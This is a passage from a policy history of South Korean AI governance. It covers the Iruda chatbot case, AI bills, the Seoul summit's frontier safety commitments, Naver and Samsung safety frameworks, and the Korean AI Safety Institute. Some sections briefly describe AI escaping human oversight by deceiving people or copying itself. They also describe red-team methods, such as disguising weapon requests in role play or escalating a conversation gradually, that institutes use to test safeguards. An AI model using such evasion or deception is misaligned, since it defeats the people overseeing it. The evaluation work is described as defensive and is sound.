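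That same year MSIT, the Information Culture Forum and a state agency for digital policy published four principles for developers, providers and users of intelligent technologies: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. For the fuller Ethical Standards, an expert group compared Korean and foreign principles, wrote a draft, and then spent a year collecting opinions from interested parties. The presidential committee adopted the standards on 23 December 2020. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, they have three basic principles (human dignity, the common good and the proper use of technology) and ten requirements, including privacy, prevention of harm and transparency.

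These requirements resembled those of other countries, but the Korean text was unusual in how openly it put industry's interests beside them. It aimed to create "a self-regulatory environment", avoid constraining research and industrial growth, and spare companies unfair burdens. In February 2022 MSIT added a self-assessment checklist for companies and a guide for developers. The guide covered only the four requirements that engineers could implement technically, according to a June 2023 survey of AI bills and policy by the law firm Shin & Kim.

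Many large companies published their own principles. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, published its principles in January 2018 and Samsung in 2019. Naver, the leading search company, SK Telecom and LG followed in 2021 and 2022. Park and colleagues attribute the similarity between official and company principles to government influence, and describe officials nudging firms through incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks. Their account is close to the events, since Lim leads the university laboratory that worked with Naver on its principles. But Kakao and Samsung published before the 2020 standards existed, and the government and companies were all borrowing from the same international documents, so similarity alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

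Ethics principles were easy for officials to ask for. The standards specified who should follow them, but nobody checked whether companies did, and those that didn't faced no penalty.

### The Iruda case

Iruda (often spelled Lee Luda) was a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female student. ScatterLab, a Seoul start-up, released it in December 2020, the same month as the Ethical Standards, and it attracted hundreds of thousands of users within weeks. Iruda used a language model to interpret users' messages and selected its replies from about 100 million real sentences by women in their twenties. ScatterLab had taken these from private conversations that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which offered to analyse their love lives.

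Users soon published the chatbot's abusive replies about women, disabled people, sexual minorities and Black people. Some replies also revealed personal details from the original conversations. ScatterLab suspended the service in January 2021 and later scrapped the model.

In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, which had reopened with stronger powers eight months earlier, ordered ScatterLab to make corrections and fined it about 103 million won, or some $90,000. The case tested the 2020 rule that let companies use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, an exception that civic groups had feared companies would stretch. The commission found that ScatterLab had not done enough to remove identifying details, and that sending whole sentences from private conversations to the public through a chatbot was not scientific research.

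This was the first time Korean authorities punished a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law, and the punishment was for misusing data. The Ethical Standards called for respect for diversity, which would have covered Iruda's abusive remarks, but the standards carried no penalty. The Korea Fair Trade Commission similarly fined Naver in 2020 and Kakao's taxi business in 2023 under competition law for adjusting their algorithms to favour their own services, and both companies went to court. In all three cases, the regulator could impose penalties under a statute and was not responsible for promoting AI.

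ScatterLab rebuilt Iruda with a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties for abusive users. The company reported that 99.78 per cent of replies in its trials were free of toxic content, and in October 2022 it released a new version that generated its own sentences. Supporters of regulating after harm occurs could fairly cite this case, in which a regulator acted within months and the company improved its product. But the approach worked because a suitable law was already in force and the harm was limited enough for a fine and a redesign to be a reasonable response. It would be much less useful against a model that had helped someone sabotage a power grid.

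The case changed the debate more than it changed policy. In May 2021 the government announced a plan for trustworthy AI built around education, checklists and a public forum. On 24 May, 120 civic groups demanded a law instead, with a national supervisor, risk assessment, transparency and a way for injured people to get redress.

### The bill of February 2023

Lawmakers had been proposing AI bills since the AlphaGo match. An early bill, from November 2019, would have required a basic plan and support for the AI industry. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body whose advice does not bind the government or the legislature, asked for protections against discrimination and surveillance (Park Cheol-eung, Asia Economy, 2020). The bill lapsed when that National Assembly's term ended.

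After Iruda, the bills differed more sharply. One bill from 2021 devoted nearly three quarters of its text to developing and using AI, and asked developers only to "endeavour" to make it trustworthy. Another, on algorithms and AI, set out specific duties for developers and rights for users, and included a category of high-risk AI similar to the one in the European Union's draft AI Act. A third, introduced in December 2022, kept the high-risk category but reduced the duties attached to it.

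On 14 February 2023, the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee approved a bill that merged seven others. It followed the usual design of a basic act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation*, the government would write a Basic Plan for AI, an AI Committee would guide development, and companies could develop AI without prior approval.

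This last rule was called "permit first, regulate afterwards". Companies could research AI and launch services freely, and the state would step in only if a problem arose. According to Park and colleagues, lawmakers took the wording from the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, a general law on how the government makes rules.

The exception was for AI in "high-risk domains". Sangchul Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, lists four groups:

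- systems that judge or score people with a significant effect on their rights and obligations;
- systems that public agencies use for decisions affecting citizens;
- systems that analyse biometric data, such as faces, for investigations or arrests;
- systems used in energy, drinking water, public health, medical devices, nuclear facilities and traffic.

A company using AI in one of these domains would have to tell users it was doing so and take measures to make the system trustworthy and safe. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* called the bill's notice and certification requirements stringent. But Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, wrote for APC, an international network of such groups, that the bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control risks, and no remedies for people harmed by AI.

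Oh overstated his case on obligations, since the bill contained two, but he was right about enforcement. Anyone could check whether a company had met its duty to inform users, but the duty to make a system safe was much vaguer. Without a penalty, a company could decide for itself how much to do about safety.

The list had another gap that attracted less attention at the time. It classified AI by use, so a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would fall under the safety duty only when someone used it in a listed domain. A developer could have trained the world's most capable model without having to test it for dangerous abilities.

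Some competing bills were stricter. One on AI accountability, introduced two weeks later, tightened the duties for high-risk systems but relied on civil penalties. Another proposed criminal punishment for developing or using prohibited kinds of AI, but it also included the permit-first rule. Shin & Kim also list proposals to make companies report AI recommendation services to the communications regulator and to let the data protection commission demand an algorithm after a leak. Several authorities stood to gain power over parts of AI, as had happened with research programmes in the 1980s.

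### The Human Rights Commission and its critics

In July 2023 the Human Rights Commission asked lawmakers to delete the permit-first rule and bring the bill closer to the European one. It wanted a longer list of high-risk domains, requirements for companies to meet before release, and power for the state to order a high-risk system suspended. It also called for human rights impact assessments, stronger remedies for users and an independent regulator.

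South Korea's independent regulators for nuclear power and personal data were good precedents for the demand for an independent AI regulator, but the AI bill left the science ministry in charge of both the industry and its supervision.

According to Oh, industry, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers opposed early regulation, arguing that Europe was regulating AI because it had fallen behind and that Korea had no reason to hurry, since Naver and Kakao were building large models. Europe's motives have little bearing on whether the rules would prevent harm. Shin & Kim describe a related fear that strict rules would threaten Korea's "AI sovereignty" while the United States and China were ahead. This concern was more serious because Korea had already experienced dependence on foreign technology, having paid Qualcomm a royalty on every CDMA handset.

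Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who also argued against the European model in the press, made the most careful case against it. He objected to applying one package of rules to every high-risk system. An elevator has to be safe and a credit score has to be fair, he argued, but the European approach imposes both requirements on both systems because they use AI. He would rather set rules for each kind of task and use international standards to measure whether a system meets them.

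This is a good objection to a broad list of high-risk uses, but it is weaker against safety rules for frontier models, because Park favoured national institutes that would evaluate the most capable models against shared standards. He and the Commission disagreed mainly about hiring software, credit scoring and similar uses. Both sides might have supported a narrow duty to test a few very large models, but the bill did not contain one.

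Industry thought the merged bill's high-risk rules were too strict, and civic groups thought its permit-first rule was too lax and began writing their own version. The merged bill made no further progress and expired when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, more than fifteen months after the committee vote.

Meanwhile, the government went back to issuing principles, publishing a charter for the digital age in September 2023 that is usually called the Digital Bill of Rights. DataGuidance links the charter to the government's preference for self-regulation in AI. In MSIT's December 2023 commentary on the charter, the minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to base AI safety norms on it and present them at the international AI safety summit due in 2024. Korea was used to such meetings, having chaired the expert group behind the OECD's 2019 AI principles. As Park and colleagues point out, most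 international norms were voluntary, so supporting them abroad put little pressure on the government to change its policy at home.

### Had the developmental state returned?

*Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024) traces the trouble over these bills to Korea's developmental approach to information technology. It argues that people came to see promotion and regulation as a binary choice between staying competitive and protecting the country against unpredictable harm. This describes the talk of AI sovereignty well, but it fits what lawmakers did less well. Their 2020 data reform combined the two aims, and the merged AI bill also tried to. The bill's problem was that it favored promotion, which would have had a plan, a committee and a ministry behind it, while safety had only two duties without penalties.

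In *When the Korean developmental state meets the data economy*, Eom and Chung argue that Korea became more of a regulatory state under democracy and globalisation, but that the developmental state revived in the mid-2010s to keep the country competitive in the digital economy. They cite a series of data plans, the AI Hub, big data platforms and a 2021 law that recognises data as an asset companies can trade. In their view, the state again initiates and coordinates, as it did in the 1960s and 1970s.

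The evidence for an active state is strong, but "revival" is harder to defend. Eom and Chung's own list of plans starts in 2012, and the robotics programme was older still, so the state had never really stopped intervening. The earlier model also did not return in full. Exporters once had to meet targets in return for state support, but a company that downloaded a speech collection from AI Hub did not. The government still supported companies but had largely stopped holding them to requirements, which a safety regulator would need to do.

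*From Developmental State to Platform State* gives a newer description of the Korean state as a platform operator. The state supplies data, computing power and standards for private companies to build on, and encourages them with market-friendly tools such as regulatory sandboxes. This description fits the Data Dam better than a comparison with the 1960s does, because the government was offering shared resources to many companies instead of assigning targets to a few.

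As a platform operator, the government could have required safety tests from companies that used its data or computers, but its plans in these years relied on voluntary principles. From 2019, regulatory sandboxes let companies apply to try out products that existing rules prohibited, usually for an initial two years. In return, officials could impose safety conditions and require insurance. But sandboxes appealed only to companies that needed an exemption, and developers of general-purpose models needed no exemption from safety testing because no Korean law yet required it.

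## The Seoul AI summit and its voluntary commitments, May 2024 onwards

On 21 and 22 May 2024, a week before the merged AI bill lapsed, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit. It followed Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea still had no AI law, but sixteen organisations that develop AI gave the two governments written promises there about severe risks. Two of them, Samsung Electronics and Naver, were Korean.

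### Who signed what

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video session for leaders on the first day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MSIT's minister, Lee Jong-ho, and his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, chaired a session for ministers on the second. Governments and companies issued five documents over the two days.

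| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as shared aims |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annexed to the declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | Sixteen organisations, later twenty | Severe risks from the most capable models |
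| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union | How governments should act on the three aims |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | Fourteen companies, later fifteen | Responsible development, investment and shared benefits |

The government texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are mostly general. The leaders took note of the companies' commitments, supported the creation of AI safety institutes and hoped to link them in a network. Korea opened its own institute in November 2024. China signed neither the declaration nor the ministerial statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

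The ministers were more specific about frontier AI, describing two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One was giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers accepted that governments had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to work with companies to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. MSIT therefore accepted, on paper, some responsibility for checking Korean developers.

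The Business Pledge came from a side event, the Global AI Forum, at KIST, a state research institute in Seoul. Lee Jong-ho called it a voluntary commitment, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), companies promised to manage risks, monitor safety incidents and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. They also promised to keep investing, help start-ups, train specialists and bring AI into traditional industries. These latter promises resemble the contents of MSIT's own AI plans.

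Six Korean companies signed this pledge: Samsung, Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Only Samsung and Naver also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the other four were developing language models too.

### Why Korea added innovation and inclusion

The Bletchley meeting had concentrated on safety. In Seoul, Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, described the agreement to pursue innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety as the summit's biggest achievement.

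Officials argued that the three aims depend on each other. The Asia Business Daily reported that leaders discussed how to reduce AI's risks while realising its potential through free research, and how to share the benefits with everyone. The ministers wanted developing countries to take part. At the KIST forum, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo gave a more commercial reason, saying that safety helped determine whether a product could last in the global market.

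A broader agenda also suited Korea, which was still trying to catch up in AI. A meeting devoted only to the dangers of the most advanced models would have been mainly about American companies. With innovation on the agenda, ministers could endorse public investment, research and training, and they encouraged low-power AI chips, which Korean chipmakers hoped to sell.

The wider agenda was hardly needed to give countries without frontier developers a reason to attend, since 28 countries, including China, had signed the Bletchley declaration when safety was the only subject. But it did not stop the two governments from obtaining much more detailed safety promises than companies had made at Bletchley.

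### What the companies promised about frontier models

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments drew on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

1. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how well the safeguards work.
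2. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It should explain how it chose them, give examples and monitor how close its models are to them.
3. It specifies how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting the model from thieves.
4. It continues developing or releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, when no safeguard is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

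Suppose a company decides that a model must never enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model could do so, the company might train it to refuse such requests and add filters. It would then test again, and if people could still get round the safeguards, it would have to withhold the model.

The signatories also promised to give staff clear responsibility for this work, be open about how they carried it out and explain what part outsiders played. Each had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

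The promise to publish a framework came closest to an enforceable requirement. It applied to named companies, it specified a document and a deadline, and anyone could check whether the document existed. A company that published nothing faced bad publicity but no fine or loss of business.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model was much harder to enforce because each company chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. Korean exporters in the 1970s, by contrast, did not set their own targets or assess their own results. Each company was supposed to share more detailed information with the government of the country where it had its headquarters, but only "as appropriate".

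Governments had good reason to leave thresholds to companies in 2024. Nobody had an accepted way to measure how much a model helped a would-be bomb-maker, and officials knew less about the models than their developers did. A fixed threshold might have been wrong within a year. But this does not explain why governments received no right to inspect the tests companies chose to run.

The definition of frontier AI created another difficulty, especially for Korean companies. The commitments covered only general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company with less capable models could sign and receive the publicity without having to test any of them. Samsung and Naver interpreted their promise to publish a framework in very different ways.

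### Naver's first framework

Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and almost eight months before the deadline. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) divided severe risks into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave biochemical weapons as its main example of misuse.

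To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It proposed estimating performance roughly from the amount of computing used in training. Naver did not specify which tests it would use or which results would be intolerable, so its framework had no threshold for stopping because of this risk.

It was also unclear which models the schedule covered. Naver listed "hyperscale AI" separately from frontier AI and gave that category no evaluation cycle. In the same document, Naver described itself as the third company in the world to build a hyperscale language model centred on its own country's language. Its main model may therefore have been outside the quarterly reviews.

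The rules on misuse were clearer. Naver classified each system by whether it had a general or special purpose, and by whether it needed few or many safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The board of directors, or its risk management committee, made the final decision. Naver also described work it had already done, including Korean-language datasets for detecting bias and a public event in April 2024 at which participants tried to make language models produce harmful answers. This work was useful for a company serving Korean users, because tests written in English can miss local insults and stereotypes, but it had less to do with weapons or loss of control.

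*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver received 10 per cent, the second-lowest score. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18. Naver's best category was governance, where it scored 18 per cent, close to the median.

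The criteria are demanding, and no company came near full marks. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in writing, so a careful developer whose document lacked detail could do badly. They gave vague wording low marks because outsiders can't check it. Naver's score is therefore good evidence that its framework contained little a regulator could hold the company to, but much weaker evidence about how Naver treated its models in practice.

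### Samsung's answer

Samsung did not announce its framework until the Paris summit in February 2025. The five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or household appliance. Samsung checks the quality of training data and tests each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. It also uses red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If they find any, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluation team then plans a new assessment.

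This procedure is sensible for consumer electronics, but it omits the main parts of the commitments Samsung had signed. It sets no threshold for severe risk and has no rule for stopping development or release.

Samsung's web page *AI Ethics* presents the framework as a way of fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which did not require companies to publish one. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments did, and they required it to focus on severe risks. By treating the document as a response to the broader pledge, Samsung could claim to have kept its word by describing ordinary product testing.

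The testing duties covered only frontier models, so Samsung could fairly argue that they did not apply to small models in refrigerators, which would not help anyone build a weapon. But Samsung also promised to publish a framework on severe risks. It could have published one explaining that none of its models was close to the frontier and describing what it would do before building one that was. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for "pre-frontier" companies.

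METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, includes twelve company policies, one of them Naver's. It lists six signatories that had published nothing, and mentions IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the promise, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung.

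On that count, one of Korea's two signatories kept the promise to publish, which was no worse than the general record. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met their commitments. It gave six of them an F and none higher than a B-.

### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver replaced its 2024 framework on 7 July 2026 and now calls the old version a "beta". *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company presented the new version at a safety forum in Seoul as a shift from checking individual models to checking the services people use.

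NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) gives three reasons for this. The company has been adding AI to search, shopping and other services; a single service may now combine several models, some from other companies; and the AI Basic Act has come into force. The first two are sound reasons to examine services as well as models. A model that is safe when it answers questions may cause harm when it can also spend a customer's money.

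The new framework classifies risks by whom they affect (users, other people or the wider "AI service ecosystem") and by the kind of harm (physical danger, economic loss or unjust discrimination). It also singles out services that use high-impact AI, the act's term for AI that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. If such a service could have a large effect, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards.

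Naver also opened an AI Safety Center in March 2026, under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Service teams follow the centre's guidance, and the board still makes the final decision. A company-wide consultation procedure covers services from planning through the period after launch. Naver had already used it for AI Tab, which it unveiled in June.

But the rules for frontier risks became weaker. Naver's new framework no longer includes a loss-of-control category, quarterly evaluations, a sixfold trigger or a table entry for systems that should not be deployed. Naver can still decide that a service does not meet its safety standards, but it has not published what result would lead to that decision.

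The Seoul signatories had agreed that they could change their methods as long as they explained why. Naver explained why it added checks on services, but not why it dropped the checks for loss of control. The timing is also odd, because Naver was introducing agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and it acknowledges that these may create risks it has yet to define.

Larger developers also retreated. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on safety in the first half of 2026. In *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점*, a report for ZDNet Korea, 이 (2026) says the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop development near a dangerous limit. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The institute graded no Korean company, so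 Naver and Samsung did not face even this limited public comparison with their competitors.

### Did the government press its own companies?

Korea had a recognised role in the arrangement as the home government of Samsung and Naver. The two companies were supposed to take its advice on thresholds where appropriate, consider its evaluations and give it information that they couldn't publish. Britain had no such position with either company. If Korea's habit of close dealing between ministries and firms was going to help with frontier safety, the arrangement was a good opportunity for it to do so.

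There is little public sign that MSIT took it. Neither company's framework describes officials helping to set a threshold or approving one. Naver reports that it works with Korea's AI Safety Institute and a state-backed testing association, but as partners in research and discussion. MSIT did not publicly object when Samsung produced a framework about household devices, or make support for either company conditional on a better framework.

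Administrative guidance often leaves no record, so officials may have pressed the companies in private. If they did, they can't have pressed Samsung very hard about severe risks. The government had the contacts to bring Korea's leading technology companies together at KIST and get their signatures within two days of a world summit. Agreeing required little of the companies, as did their contributions to the AI research centre in 2016.

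The ministry had limited power to demand more. Samsung could finance itself and sold most of its products abroad, and no law required it to publish a frontier framework. Officials controlled research grants and public datasets, and could have asked for a severe-risk policy in return, but they would have been using those resources as leverage against companies they were also trying to promote.

Naver had its own reasons to publish early. It wanted to help other countries build "sovereign" AI, national models suited to their languages and cultures, and included this ambition in its 2024 framework. A safety policy could reassure foreign governments considering a purchase. Naver's prompt compliance is therefore weak evidence of the Korean government's influence.

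### Preparation for law, or a substitute?

Many people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

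They argue that a company has to learn to assess severe risks before a regulator can usefully require such assessments. Writing a framework makes the company decide who is responsible, which tests to run and who can stop a release. Lawmakers can then turn the better promises into duties. Stelling and colleagues describe two places where this has begun. Developers can show compliance with European Union law by signing a code that requires a safety framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

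The opposite argument is that voluntary promises make legislation seem less urgent and let companies choose the terms. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in July 2026 that such promises had never been enough. Korean companies were used to choosing their own terms. AI Matters reports that Naver's self-regulation committee listed the AI safety framework among its initiatives, alongside faster payments to sellers and better user interfaces. Even the Californian approach gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

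South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the summit, so the pledges did not prevent legislation there. There is also little sign that they delayed it, since the previous bill had been stuck for more than a year before the summit.

Naver's experience gives each side some support. By the time the act took effect, Naver had a board committee with authority over AI risks and several years of practice in reviewing services, which should make legal duties easier to carry out. It then rebuilt its framework partly around the act's category of high-impact AI, and the new version no longer included its promises on loss of control. A new business strategy may explain much of that change, and one company is a small sample. Still, by July 2026, fewer of the 2024 promises remained as a possible basis for Korean law.

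## Korea's AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

By the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Samsung and Naver had made written safety promises, but South Korea had no public body devoted to testing their models. The government announced at the summit that it would found one, according to 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy and Research Institute. Korea's AI Safety Institute opened six months later. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models from Korea and abroad, all after their release.

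### A safety institute inside ETRI

MSIT put the institute under ETRI, the state laboratory behind the CDMA telephone system, and held the opening ceremony on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* says the institute's mandate is to respond to risks from AI's technical limitations, from misuse and from loss of control. The institute would also represent Korea in an international network of safety institutes.

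On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form an AI safety consortium with the institute. They planned to develop and try out safety frameworks, study how Korea should respond to international norms, and cooperate on technology. This work did not require members to submit models for testing.

The institute was a public laboratory working with companies, the same arrangement ETRI had used to develop TDX and CDMA. But manufacturers had to pass the CDMA tests before they could sell their equipment, while AI companies could sell products the institute had not examined.

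The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised at its opening to help Korean companies minimise "risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness". Its mission statement, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, likewise includes helping Korean companies compete and expand abroad, alongside evaluating risks. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, the institute advises companies on foreign regulations and certification. It also collects information about AI accidents and studies how AI could expose weaknesses in national infrastructure.

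The promise to companies does not have to weaken the tests. Foreign customers may want an independent evaluation before they buy, and a certificate that every applicant receives would soon be worth little to them. But an institute that both coaches companies through evaluations and decides whether their models are dangerous has some reason to be lenient with its clients.

### Six technical evaluators

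In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, released figures he had obtained from MSIT and the institute. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that the evaluation office had seven employees, six of whom tested models while the other dealt with law and standards. The six testers had five servers with graphics processors (GPUs) for running AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company.

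| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | | 8.9 billion won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 by the end of 2026, later 200 | More than 80 billion won, including a supplementary budget |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | | About 121.6 billion won |

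The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because the Korean one covers a single office and the British one a whole institute. Even so, Britain has at least sixteen times as many technical staff as Korea has evaluators. Lee's office said that five servers were too few to test models with trillions of parameters properly. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a larger model needs more machines to run.)

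ETNews' *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026) reports that MSIT sets aside 6.149 trillion won for AI models, computing and data in its 2027 budget plan, and 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, which includes work on deepfakes and ethics as well as testing. The ratio is 224 to one, up from 36 to one in 2024.

That ratio slightly overstates the neglect, since computing hardware costs far more than evaluators and the safety budget is due to grow by 36 per cent. But excluding one GPU purchase of 3.85 trillion won from the larger figure would still leave a ratio of about 84 to one. A ministry buying that many processors could provide its safety institute with more than five servers.

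### How the institute tests a model

According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, assessment begins with choosing risks serious enough to need national attention. Its two examples, help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight, are almost the same as the ones ministers singled out at the Seoul summit.

For each risk, the institute works with companies and universities on an evaluation framework of indicators, standards and methods. It then builds a dataset of questions or tasks and the software to run them. To test for biological risk, for instance, evaluators might ask a model directly about growing a dangerous pathogen, then hide the same request in a role play or split it into harmless-looking steps. They need to find out whether the model has the knowledge and whether its safeguards keep users from accessing it.

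To test an AI agent, evaluators have to watch it use several tools in a virtual environment until it finishes a task, the institute's director said in an interview (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*). In a cyberattack test, the agent would have to find a weakness, enter the system and reach its target, whereas older tests set separate security puzzles. Evaluators have to repeat these long tests, which makes the shortage of servers more serious. When 정 visited the institute for ETNews, its tests covered cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*).

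### Why tests in Korean can give different results

Kim said in the same interview that a model's safety results can change when evaluators ask the questions in Korean instead of English. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in the other. Tests written in English can also miss harms that are specific to Korea.

*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean dataset built to cover this gap. Specialists in AI, education and psychology adapted 35 risk factors from two foreign lists, choosing those that mattered in Korea and were practical to turn into test material. University researchers wrote the first tenth of the material by hand, and paid workers recruited online produced the rest from these samples. Three people labelled each item independently, and a separate group of experts checked for errors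 and bias. The dataset has 11,480 items, about 83 per cent of them text and the rest images, video and audio.

The items also vary in form. Some are plain or multiple-choice questions, while others give the model a role to play or steer a long conversation gradually towards a dangerous subject. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when the conversation builds up to it slowly.

AssurAI is much better suited to testing a public chatbot than to testing for the most severe risks. It has categories for weapons and warfare, but most of its 35 factors concern content such as hate speech, sexual material, fraud and political manipulation. Its category "loss of human agency and autonomy" refers to users who stop thinking for themselves, not to a model escaping its operators' control, so the institute needs other tests for that risk.

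### Joint tests with foreign institutes

The international network began work in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, a week before the Korean institute opened. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Slides from Korea AISI and the network's reports describe three rounds of joint testing.

| Round | Models | Subjects |
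|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Two models as agents and two as judges in the fraud and data-leak tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |

The second round is the most relevant to Korean-language testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which has a chapter on Korean, examined how well safeguards worked, how good the models' refusals were and how reliably automatic evaluators scored the answers. In its slides, the Korean institute cautions that translation was imperfect, scoring was partly subjective and automatic scoring had limits. A gap between a model's Korean and English results may therefore come from the test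 as well as from the model.

In the third round, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), people checked the agents' behaviour and could consult the judge models' verdicts. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and treated the results as secondary. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

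South Korea took part in these exercises more than it directed them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes published the first exercise before the Korean one existed, and the network's testing software came from Singapore and Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classified each member's role in the three rounds, separating authority over a test's design from the ability to run the models. It found no published joint exercise by the whole network after July 2025.

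The network's members met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good evaluation practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. Shared methods are necessary for the Korean institute director's main aim abroad, which is for other countries to accept Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

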